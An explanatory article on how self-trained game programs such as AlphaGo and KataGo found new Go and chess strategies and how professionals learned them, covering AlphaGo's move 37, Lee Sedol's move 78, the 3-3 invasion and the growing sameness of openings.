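# Novel strategies from superhuman game AIs that human experts learned to use

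## How self-trained game programs find strategies, and what it means for a person to learn one

A self-trained game program becomes strong at a game largely by playing against copies of itself, a method researchers call self-play. The method goes back to backgammon programs of the 1990s and became famous in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. Lee had won 18 world titles. Much of what these programs play is what a human expert would play, but they have also found moves and plans that experts had rejected or never considered, and professional players have since adopted a number of these.

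### The two main games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. The aim is to surround more territory than the opponent (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*). A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. A player captures a group (one stone, or several of the same colour joined along the lines) by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, cannot be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass. Players count lines from the nearest edge, so the "3-3 point" is the corner point on the third line from two edges. Players call standard corner sequences joseki.

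In chess, a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that the opponent cannot parry, and many games between strong players end in a draw. Letters a to h name the columns, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows, counted from White's side. "Qc1" means that the queen moves to c1, and "h4", with no piece letter, means that a pawn moves to h4. The kingside is the half of the board from e to h, and the queenside is the half from a to d. Pawns only move forward, so a player can never undo a pawn advance. In a sacrifice, a player gives up a pawn or piece for some other advantage, such as an attack.

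### From self-play to a move

Go has far too many possible sequences of moves for a program to search them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves in a typical position and about 150 moves in a game, compared with about 35 and 80 for chess. A program therefore has to consider fewer moves in each position and stop searching before the end of the game. AlphaGo used a separate neural network for each of these tasks. Its policy network gave every legal move a probability of being worth playing, so the search could concentrate on the likelier ones. Its value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, so the search could stop there.

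DeepMind trained the networks in stages. The policy network first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions on an internet Go server, and it came to predict 57% of them correctly. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves a little more probable and the loser's a little less. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, regardless of the margin. The copy eventually beat the original in more than 80% of games. It then played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each game. DeepMind used only one position per game because a network trained on whole games had memorised their results instead of learning to judge positions.

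During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by running many simulations to build a tree of possible moves and replies.

1. Starting from the position on the board, it moves down the tree, choosing a move at every position by the rule given below, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. It adds a new position there, and the policy network supplies probabilities for the moves in it.
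3. It obtains a value for the position. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast, crude playout to the end of the game.
4. It carries this value back up the tree and updates the average for every move along the path.

The rule for choosing the next move to examine is

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\left[\,Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\,\right]$$

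Here $s$ is the position and $a$ a legal move in it. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of all the simulations that have gone through that move, $P(s,a)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have visited it. The sum runs over all legal moves $b$, so it is the total number of visits. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores, and "arg max" selects the move for which the bracket is largest. The second term is a bonus that grows with the policy network's probability and shrinks as visits to the move increase.

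In a made-up example, $c$ is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations from some position. A natural-looking move has probability 0.40, 80 visits and an average value of 0.52, on a scale from −1 to 1. An odd-looking move has probability 0.01, one visit and a value of 0.55. The natural move scores 0.52 + 0.40 × 10/81, or about 0.57. The odd move scores 0.55 + 0.01 × 10/2, or 0.60, so it gets the next simulation. If its value stays high, it will keep getting simulations. At the end, the program plays the move with the most visits.

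A program can choose a move that its own policy network rated as very improbable, as AlphaGo did with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol (a 1-in-10,000 move, according to DeepMind's *AlphaGo*). But a very low probability can also long delay the search's first visit to a good move. In AlphaGo these probabilities came from the network trained on human moves, so the search started from the moves people tend to play and departed from them only where its value estimates favored others. This network worked better inside the search than the stronger self-play version. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people choose from a more varied set of promising moves.

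AlphaGo Zero had no human habits to begin from. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe one network that outputs both the move probabilities $p$ and the value $v$, and that starts with random weights. In every position of a self-play game the program runs 1,600 simulations. The visit counts give a second set of probabilities, $\pi$, which usually favours much stronger moves than $p$ does, because the search has looked at what follows. The program picks its move from $\pi$, plays the game out and records the winner, $z$. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

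$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The third, with its constant $k$, keeps the weights small, which guards against memorising. The adjusted network then guides the next round of games, and no part of this loop uses human judgements of moves. A move that took hundreds of simulations to find in one round may be the network's top suggestion a few rounds later, so the search can start from there and go deeper.

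After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. During training it rediscovered several standard human joseki, and it later favoured variations that were previously unknown. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners are taught. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games, which predicted human moves better but played much worse. They take this as a hint that AlphaGo Zero's strategy may differ in kind from human play, but a player can also depart from human moves by making fewer mistakes within the same strategy.

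### The programs, and what they let players see

| Program | Date | How it learned | What players could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (Go) | First professional match October 2015; Lee Sedol match March 2016 | Human games, then self-play | Published games |
| Leela (Go) | Neural-network version February 2017 | Neural network alongside hand-written Go knowledge | Evaluation of any position |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | October 2017 | Self-play from the rules alone | Published games |
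| Leela Zero (Go) | October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero's method, on volunteers' computers | Evaluation of any position |
| AlphaZero (chess, shogi, Go) | December 2017 | Self-play from the rules alone | Published games |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | January 2018 | AlphaZero's method, on volunteers' computers | Evaluation of any position |
| KataGo (Go) | 2019 | Self-play, with much less computing | Evaluation of any position |
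| Stockfish with a neural network (chess) | August 2020 | Network trained on evaluations of millions of positions | Evaluation of any position |

The last column matters most for human learning. DeepMind published games but did not release the programs. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced the program of that name and offered a set of its games to download. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) included ten of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish, then the reigning champion among chess programs. Published games do not show how a program would have responded if its opponent had played differently. Shin and colleagues describe Go players discussing what AlphaGo had intended, though they could only guess.

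The public programs let players check moves for themselves. Leela Zero displayed the moves it was examining, a win probability for each, and the continuation it expected. Players could also enter a move of their own and see how it affected the win probability. They call a program used this way an engine. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, point out that players can learn from this feedback whether a choice was good or poor, but not why. Choi and colleagues date the change from Leela in early 2017, while Shin and colleagues date it from Leela Zero that October, so the "before" and "after" periods in the two studies do not cover the same months.

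KataGo greatly reduced the computing power needed for such training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, KataGo overtook a leading rival that had needed thousands of them for two weeks.

Chess players had owned superhuman engines for years before AlphaZero, but the way those engines judged a position later changed. The older Stockfish added up weighted features that human experts had chosen, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the alternative, a network that works from basic inputs and learned from evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish kept its older search, so Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess*, classes the result as a hybrid. Stockfish's developers credit the network for the jump in strength of Stockfish 12, which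 typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous version.

### Where the strength comes from

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) name three possible sources of a program's superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over what people already know, and knowledge that people do not have. A student can learn from the last two but not from the first, since nobody can imitate a program's computing power.

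Silver, Hubert and colleagues' full account of AlphaZero, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (December 2018), reports that it examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost 6, and it still came out ahead in a match where it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The results show that its network judged positions, and chose which ones to examine, better than Stockfish's handcrafted rules did. They don't show that AlphaZero won by understanding rather than calculation, or how its judgment compares with a grandmaster's, since examining 60,000 positions a second would give any grandmaster a huge advantage.

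DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, having it play whichever move it rated most probable. It reached 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144, and AlphaGo Zero with search was rated 5,185. The network alone therefore played at roughly professional strength, and search added about 2,100 points. These contributions can't be fully separated, because the network learned its judgement from searches. Even so, a good part of these programs' superhuman strength comes from calculation that no person could do in their head.

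New combinations of known ideas are hard to tell apart from ideas people don't have, and Schut and colleagues, for simplicity, treat both as superhuman knowledge. In chess, newer engines often push the h-pawn up the board to cramp the enemy king. Doknjas notes that this idea is not new, and that these engines just rate it much higher than earlier ones did. AlphaGo Zero's previously unknown joseki are harder to classify. The sequences were new, but every stone in them may serve a purpose that a professional would recognise, and whether they count as new ideas depends on how much detail one uses to describe the old ones.

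### Copying, applying, explaining

People also learn from a program to different degrees. A player can copy the program's move in a position already studied with it, apply the idea to find the right move in a position that nobody has put through an engine, or explain why the move works. For example, someone who has memorised a new joseki can play it whenever that corner comes up. But stones elsewhere on the board may make the sequence a bad one, and only a player who understands its purpose will know when to avoid it. Players tend to get no further than copying when a move works purely by calculation, because a move that is good due to one tactical detail twenty moves later teaches them very little about other positions.

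Shin and colleagues model a player as a way of evaluating positions and a rule for choosing moves. In this model, a player can copy a move by adding one entry to the rule, without changing how they evaluate positions, but applying an idea generally requires changing that evaluation.

Game records do not clearly separate the grades of learning. Choi and colleagues argue that because professionals may not consult an engine during a match, their better moves must come from what they have learned. But they could have simply memorised those moves. Early moves recur often enough for players to rely heavily on memory, while positions in the middle of a game seldom repeat, so closer agreement with an engine there is stronger evidence that a player is applying what they learned rather than recalling moves.

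An engine outputs numbers and continuations, and any reason a player gives for them is the player's own hypothesis, which can sound convincing and still be wrong. The player can test it by checking whether it predicts the engine's choices in new positions. Conversely, strong players often find a move without being able to say what led them to it. Schut and colleagues, who look for concepts in AlphaZero's internal activations, do not require an explanation. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and test whether another player gets better at choosing moves after receiving it.

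## AlphaGo's move 37

AlphaGo played black in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, in Seoul on 10 March 2016, having won the first game the day before. Its opening was already unusual, and Kierulf (2016) describes two early moves in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, a blog post from the same day. At move 13, AlphaGo left the bottom of the board without first extending there (adding a second stone along the edge to give its position room). Professionals always extend first. At move 15, it threatened to cut through a gap in White's stones, a threat that players usually save for much later. About an hour into the game, at move 37, AlphaGo's operator placed a black stone in a largely open area on the right side, diagonally below a lone white stone.

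Move 37 was a shoulder hit, in which the attacking stone sits one line further from the edge than its target and presses it down. The defender typically crawls along underneath and takes territory at the edge, while the attacker builds a wall facing the center. Whether this is a good trade depends on how far from the edge it happens. A defender crawling along the third line encloses two points of territory with each stone, and players accepted that as a fair exchange for the wall. But Lee's stone was on the fourth line and AlphaGo's on the fifth, so each stone Lee added would enclose three points, which seemed too generous. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* explains that the move appeared to give Lee territory instead of limiting it.

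Michael Redmond, a top-ranked (9 dan) professional, was commentating in English. One viewer recalls in *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, apparently assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, also found the move odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. He said he had never seen a human play it. Fan had an advantage over the other observers because he had spent five months advising DeepMind and playing against the program.

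According to Go Magic, the stone later linked distant parts of the board and supported several weak black groups at once. Kierulf adds that Black ended up with about ten points of territory there. According to the American Go E-Journal, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point, when the professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead. After losing, Lee said that he had never felt he was leading and that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game, the Future of Life Institute reported.

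SHINE, a Shanghai news site, described commentators who first suspected mistakes or software errors and later decided the moves must have been deliberate. AlphaGo's win probably had a lot to do with this change of mind. Nobody in the room was strong enough to check the move independently, so the win was their best evidence that it was good.

### One in ten thousand

After the match, Google said that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". DeepMind's current page says the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", leaving out the key words "by a human". The number almost certainly came from AlphaGo's policy network, which was trained on games from an internet server, so it estimates how likely a player like those in the training games would be to choose that point in that position. It does not measure how likely AlphaGo was to play the move or how good the move was.

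The figure is a network's extrapolation rather than a count, because the exact position had almost certainly never come up before. Networks can be poorly calibrated for very rare events. The players on the server were also mostly amateurs, so the figure isn't quite the chance that a top professional would have played the move.

After 36 moves a Go board has about 325 empty points, so a player choosing at random would pick any given point about once in 325 tries. The network's estimate of the chance that a human would play move 37, 1 in 10,000, was therefore about 30 times lower than chance alone would give. But the figure is so small partly because it refers to one particular point, and most positions contain many unlikely moves. If 200 points each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, people would play one of them about once every 50 moves, or four times in a 200-move game.

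### How the search could choose it

In AlphaGo's search, a move's score is its average value plus a bonus proportional to its policy-network probability. A probability of 1 in 10,000 makes the bonus tiny, but an unvisited move's bonus keeps growing as the search simulates other moves.

The following numbers are invented, except for the probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose $c$, which scales the bonus, is 5. A natural move has probability 0.40, receives four fifths of all visits and has an average value of 0.05. An odd move has probability 0.0001, no visits and a starting value of 0, which means an even game.

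| Simulations so far | Natural move's score | Odd move's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075 | 0 + 0.050 = 0.050 |
| 19,600 | 0.05 + 0.018 = 0.068 | 0 + 0.070 = 0.070 |
| 19,601, after one visit to the odd move returns 0.12 | 0.068 | 0.12 + 0.035 = 0.155 |

The search first visits the odd move shortly before the 19,600th simulation (the table uses exactly 19,600 for simplicity). If the value network rates the resulting position highly, further visits depend mainly on the move's average value, and its low probability hardly matters any more. AlphaGo played the move with the most visits, so the odd move must keep its high average for roughly another 16,000 simulations to overtake the natural move. AlphaGo examined some 60,000 positions a second and usually spent about a minute on a move, so it had plenty of time for this.

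However, the first estimate matters a great deal. If that one visit had returned −0.10 instead of 0.12, the odd move's score would have dropped to −0.065, and the search would not have visited it again until about 380,000 simulations had run. The search can therefore overlook a good move whose merits only show several moves later.

### How good it was, and how new

Today's programs can evaluate the move more accurately than anyone could in 2016. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, starting with two extra stones on the board. He won the second game with a strategy he had prepared for over a month, according to the Korean newspaper column *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026).

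KataGo would have played the same point as AlphaGo after first making one other exchange of moves, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). In *what was so great about move 37*, KataGo's main developer reports that a recent version of its policy network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, which makes it one of the network's top candidates. That is 2,500 times the probability from AlphaGo's policy network, and AlphaGo found the move only through search. KataGo learned from self-play, so its probabilities reflect how strong programs play rather than how people played on a server.

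But the developer also notes that KataGo's estimate of who is winning barely changes over move 37 and the next few moves. Move 37 was good, but it did not decide the game. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about equally good.

This is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's version. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls the move decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be just where AlphaGo needed it. The stone may well have been useful by then, but a program that keeps choosing moves that work well with its existing stones will often make an early stone look planned. AlphaGo also could not have calculated a hundred moves ahead. In the KataGo developer's view, the difficulty was judging whether the resulting shapes would be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, which no program can settle by calculation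 alone.

The new part of move 37 was the judgement that this trade was worth making in this position. Shoulder hits were a standard technique, and one on the fifth line might have made sense in another position, but professionals were surprised to see it here. Fan's statement that he had never seen a human play it is some evidence of novelty, but it rests on one player's memory, not a search of the historical record. Such a search wouldn't settle much either, because most games have diverged from all earlier ones by move 37, so almost any move is new in that exact sequence.

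According to the KataGo developer, that judgement is the same kind of intuition that lets top professionals find moves strong amateurs would never consider, though programs have more of it. The developer also doubts that anyone could usefully explain move 37 in words, because it depends on a general feeling for which positions are preferable. Professionals may now have a different feeling for such positions, but if so, they probably acquired it by practising with engines rather than from an explanation.

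### Lee's move 78

Lee had already lost the first three games, and therefore the match, when he played game four on 13 March. Playing white, he took territory early and let AlphaGo build a large area of influence, which he planned to invade at the last minute. AlphaGo was leading by about ten points when Lee played move 78, a wedge (a stone placed between two enemy stones). AlphaGo's position worsened after that, and Lee won the game. Google also gave this move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and DeepMind notes that it became known as "God's Touch".

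The wedge probably should have failed. Garlock (2016) reported the next day, in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, that Redmond had reviewed the game closely and become convinced that the wedge didn't work. Go Magic says that modern engines still give Black a comfortable lead after it. Players in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* worked out where AlphaGo went wrong. Lee's stone was at L11 (letters mark the columns and numbers the rows). AlphaGo answered at K10, but one strong amateur argued that L10, directly below the wedge, would have been better. Even a professional who had been commenting on the game said that he hadn't seen L10.

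Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was move 79, its immediate reply to the wedge, but that the program only registered it at around move 87. One of the forum players suggested that the wedge's low probability was to blame. AlphaGo can reuse work from its searches on earlier turns, but it had hardly examined the wedge before Lee played it, so it had to start almost from nothing, and it still took only its usual minute or so to answer. Another player objected that more time would probably not have helped, because AlphaGo's estimate stayed high for several more moves, so the problem must have been too deep in the search tree for it to find. The two explanations are compatible, since the low probability explains why AlphaGo was unprepared for the wedge and the depth of the problem explains why its search didn't recover after Lee played it.

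The shared figure shows only that a network that predicts human moves rated both moves as unlikely, and a human did play move 78. That move won the game although it was probably unsound, whereas move 37 was sound but changed little. The two moves also called on different skills. Move 37 depended on overall judgement, an area in which the KataGo developer says people never outplay the top programs. Move 78 led to sharp tactics, where professionals can still occasionally calculate better than a program.

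At the press conference, Lee said he had perhaps never felt so good about winning a single game (Lee and Park, 2017, *Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'*). But in 2020, after retiring, he put the win down to luck and said AlphaGo had influenced his decision to retire (Kim, *Lee Sedol*).

### What players took from the match

There is little sign that professionals learned move 37 as a technique. The KataGo developer says that later surprises from Go programs had a much bigger impact on how professionals play. At first, professionals took something more general from AlphaGo, a willingness to try moves they had been taught to avoid. In a collection of comments that Google DeepMind (2017) published a year after the match, Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, said that AlphaGo made players feel freer and that no move was impossible any more. DeepMind chose which comments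 to publish, so they may be more enthusiastic than professionals were overall. But the American Go E-Journal's report on game four had already quoted someone as saying that people were starting to rethink moves they once considered bad.

In a statement on DeepMind's site, Lee says he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but after seeing move 37 he decided, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) repeats that view and admits that he had expected an easy victory. He also writes that teaching has changed, because students can learn far more from games that AI has played.

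Outside Go, "move 37" has become shorthand for any effective idea from an AI that people would not have thought of. In his anniversary essay of 10 March 2026, Hassabis says a DeepMind coding program had its own "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. He adds that AlphaGo found a new strategy within a game people had given it, but that true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go.

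Lee's anniversary statement, in the same essay, hardly concerns Go. He calls the match a preview of the AI era that showed people it was already arriving. The day before, he had demonstrated a Go model for an AI startup at the hotel where he played AlphaGo, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* reported. In a lecture that July, he said the programs had widened the gap between top professionals and the rest because the top players make better use of them, according to 서울신문's *'알파고 대국' 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026).

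## What Go professionals changed after strong programs became public

Professionals changed their openings first, starting before most of them had a strong program to consult. Around New Year 2017, AlphaGo played online games against top professionals under the name Master. One idea from those games, an early invasion of the corner, spread through professional play within five months.

### The invasion at the 3-3 point

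Players often begin with a stone on the star point, four lines from each of the two nearest edges. The stone is useful toward the center but leaves the corner open, so the opponent can invade diagonally beneath it, on the 3-3 point. *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* (Lin, 2017) says that players would once have been ridiculed for invading under an unsupported star stone. Professionals invaded there only when the usual approach from the side no longer worked, for instance because the star stone already had support in both directions.

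The objection was to what the other player got in return. Suppose White has a stone at D4, in the bottom left corner, and Black invades. The textbook sequence was twelve moves long.

| Moves | Black | White | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | C3 | D3 | Black invades, and White blocks the way along the bottom |
| 3–4 | C4 | C5 | Black pushes up the side, and White bends around in front |
| 5–6 | B5 | C6 | Black bends around White's stone, and White extends |
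| 7–8 | B6 | C7 | Black crawls along the second line, and White lengthens the wall |
| 9–10 | D2 | E2 | Black bends along the bottom, and White blocks |
| 11–12 | C2 | F3 | Black connects, and White covers the gap at E3 |

Black gets the corner and the next turn but gives White a strong wall facing the rest of the board. Early in the game that space is still empty, so the wall can help White in almost any later fight nearby. The small corner therefore seemed to be worth less than the wall.

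AlphaGo's innovation was to leave out the last four moves of the old sequence. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, concede that this makes Black's corner slightly less secure, but Black has taken the territory and given White only moderate influence. Black can still escape up the left side or finish the sequence later, and White can't stop both.

*The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021), a post on the Go strategy blog "resigning in sente", explains why the omission helps. It is Black's turn after both move 8 and move 12, so the last two exchanges gain Black no time. But they strengthen White, because the stones at E2 and F3 make the bottom side harder to enter and ease a weakness at D5, where Black might otherwise cut White's stones apart. Black's corner survives without the exchanges, even if White moves there first, as long as Black replies correctly. An extra move in the corner is therefore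 slow for either player, and Black can play elsewhere, preferably somewhere that makes White's wall less useful.

Professionals had been right about the result of the twelve-move sequence. In May 2017, Lin wrote that players still considered White's wall far better than Black's corner at the end. Their mistake was to treat the last four moves as part of the invasion. Lin says that anyone who had learned the sequence played those moves automatically.

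Master invaded this way at move 19 against Kim Jiseok and at move 29 against Gu Zihao. The earliest human game in Lin's collection, between Yu Zhiying and Park Yeonghun, dates from 27 March 2017. A month later Li Zhe invaded at move 7 against Li Xuanhao. The world champion Ke Jie then used the invasion in almost every official game, and played it at move 6 on 16 May.

Players first saw the invasion as a way to take the corner, concede a wall and then limit that wall with an extension. Li Zhe argued that its real purpose was to take away the star stone's base, the space along the edge where a group can easily make eyes, so that Black could attack White's wall. To prepare this attack, Li Zhe placed a stone at move 15 that split White's side of the board. Ke Jie's winning streak with the invasion fits Li Zhe's hypothesis, but it is weak evidence because a world champion tends to win anyway.

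Defenders adapted too. According to resigning in sente, White's extension at C6 has largely disappeared from high-level openings, because it brings White only modest influence and leaves Black with the next turn. White can instead keep the corner by bending a second time, at B6, but this lets Black capture a stone outside and move next. White can also extend instead of bending at C5, which typically gives up the corner but gains outside influence and the next turn. The right choice depends on the rest of the board.

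### Other borrowed ideas

AlphaGo also introduced a new variation in the "Magic Sword", a notoriously complicated family of corner sequences. In the usual result, one player takes the corner and the other the side. AlphaGo often preferred to let itself be shut in, taking territory and leaving the opponent a powerful wall. Baker and Fan say most players would not have considered this. AlphaGo then approached the wall from outside, and if the opponent didn't spend a move reinforcing it, the wall could become a target. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, soon tried the variation in a tournament and won.

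Ke Jie borrowed a different idea when he played AlphaGo in May 2017, placing an early stone on the 3-3 point of an empty corner. DeepMind (2017) noted that few players put a stone there, but AlphaGo often did.

The programs valued each wall according to the stones around it, so these cases don't show that professionals had overrated walls in general. Baker and Fan also show a game in which AlphaGo let its opponent take three corners and relied on influence across the whole board, and at move 37 against Lee Sedol it offered territory in exchange for a wall. Valuing walls case by case is much harder to teach than a rule that they are worth more or less than people thought.

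### Training with KataGo

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, opens KataGo every morning. A blue spot marks the program's recommended next move. Shin follows these suggestions and rearranges the stones to work out the reasons for them. Before a match, this takes up most of Shin's waking hours. Michelle Kim described the routine in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (MIT Technology Review, February 2026), which Griffin (2026) reposted as *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. Many professionals also play practice games against KataGo, according to an interview by Lantz in *go lives*.

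A win probability gives a player little to reason from. KataGo also estimates the final score and predicts who will own each point on the board. Suppose one move leaves a player with a 96% chance of winning and an expected lead of 14 points, while another leaves 95% and 11 points. The win probabilities are almost the same, but the second move is three points worse by the score estimate, and the ownership predictions can show where the points were lost.

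A player can use the same method to study the 3-3 invasion by adding the four omitted moves and comparing the predictions before and after. If the corner belongs to Black either way but the bottom side now leans more toward White, the exchanges hurt Black along the bottom, and the player can look there for the reason.

KataGo's developer gave winning the most weight and added a smaller reward for points, so the program's preferred move is not always the one that gains the most territory. Michelle Kim's article overstates the role of points when it says that KataGo learned to maximise its score instead of just learning to win.

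Even with these aids, top players don't understand all of the program's choices. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in Go, needed time to abandon what she had learned in years of training. She describes learning from AI as developing "a gut feeling, an intuition" more than reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says top players can imitate the moves but haven't yet worked out the general principles behind them. The 3-3 invasion is a partial exception, since players can clearly explain why the four moves are bad.

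Amateurs may use engines more narrowly. Karlsson reports one observer's impression from online forums that amateurs mostly look for moves where their win probability suddenly drops, so they can work on their biggest mistakes.

### How closely players match the program

Shin is nicknamed "Shintelligence" because Shin's moves so often match those of AI. The usually cited match rate is 37.5%, compared with an average of 28.5% among all the players studied. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* (2026) presents the 37.5% figure as current, but it comes from a 2022 Korean Baduk League study (baduk is Korean for Go).

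A move that matches the program's choice does not show that the player copied it. Some moves, such as saving a large group from capture, are obvious to everyone, and a strong player finds many others independently. The match rate also depends on which program is used and on how many good moves a position offers, because the program's second choice does not count as a match even if it is nearly as good.

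Many players told Michelle Kim that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to what AI suggests. This is hard to reconcile with the league's average of 28.5% matching moves. If the first 50 moves of a 200-move game all matched, an average of 28.5% would leave only 7 matches among the other 150 moves. That is less than 5%, which is implausibly low for professionals. Unless the league left out part of the opening, complete agreement over 50 moves can't have been typical in 2022. Players clearly memorise much of the opening, but the claim probably describes some games much better than others.

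### Sameness and creativity

There is better evidence that openings have become more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined corner sequences (the first eight alternating moves in a corner) in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The four most common sequences made up a steady 8–13% of the total before Leela's release in February 2017, and as much as 37% afterwards. The sequence that became the most popular had hardly ever appeared before 2017 but soon accounted for 18.7%.

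Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the sequences' squared shares. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular sequences to 20. For equally popular sequences, the index is 1 divided by the number of sequences.

Under the eight-move definition, the study would count the old and new versions of the 3-3 invasion as the same sequence, because they differ only after move 8. It could show that players invaded more often, but not that they had dropped the last four moves. Counting corner sequences is also of little use for studying the middle of the game. Choi and colleagues found that players now spend less time on these sequences and more on the later stages, where they can't prepare in advance.

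Ke Jie was among the quickest to adopt the 3-3 invasion, but by 2021 complained that the same openings kept recurring, which was "very tiring and painful to watch". Lee Sedol, who studied Go as an art, objects to the whole way of learning, and told Michelle Kim that copying moves from an answer key isn't art. In The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, Lee grants that AlphaGo found moves that convention would have kept people from considering, but says Go has become "a game with a predetermined answer".

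Others saw more room for invention. In 2017 the world champion Shi Yue said AlphaGo had brought many new elements to the game. The Korean commentator Park Jeong-sang says new techniques have become popular and moves that were once common sense have vanished. Shin says people can still play "a kind of Go that tells a story" that only a human can tell.

Both sides have a point, because players dropped one set of conventions after studying the programs and then adopted another. In early 2017, professionals had a few dozen published games and had to work out for themselves what the new moves were for, as Li Zhe did. Once they could look up an engine's preferred move in any position, they had less reason to experiment in the opening, since a player who deviates from it risks starting the middle game behind. The figures support Ke Jie's complaint about openings, but they don't show that the whole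 game has become less creative.

Players can also get stronger while finding the game less interesting. Shin lost the first game of the July 2026 handicap match against KataGo, won the second by 4.5 points (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*), and won the deciding game two days later by 11.5 points (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). That September, Lee called the difference between Shin's ability and Lee's own "heaven and earth" and said Go had shown how quickly people improve by studying AI, as 장 (2026) reported in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다[AI월드 2026]*. Lee also told Michelle Kim that AI might help people play a masterpiece, a nearly flawless game between two equally matched players.

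### Who gained access to training

For decades, ambitious players studied under top men and played their hardest practice games in male circles. Nam says women rarely had these opportunities but can now study with AI. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin. Two years later Kim Chae-young, the only woman taking part, won the Korean Go League's postseason playoffs. Kim says AI also helped psychologically, because top male players used to seem invincible until analysing their games with AI revealed how many mistakes they made.

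These examples are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the women's progress is due to AI. In Matovic's *Article* (2026), a thread on a computer-chess forum, one commenter asks why engines have not narrowed the gap between men and women in chess. Another suggests that women in Go had more to gain from engines because the game's traditional training, in which students often lived in a master's house, had been harder for women to enter.

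The argument about access should also apply to players who live far from the main training centers, since KataGo is free and runs on a home computer. Michelle Kim's article gives no examples of such players, but it reports that AI has narrowed the gap between players in general by helping everyone improve their openings. Lee believes the gap at the top has widened.

Choi and colleagues found that the strongest players adopted the new openings most. In 2021, the ten most common corner sequences made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. The researchers think stronger players understand the program's unexplained suggestions better and know how to continue after them. But a player can adopt an opening without understanding it, so these shares can't show who learned the most from the programs.

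## How much better professional Go players became

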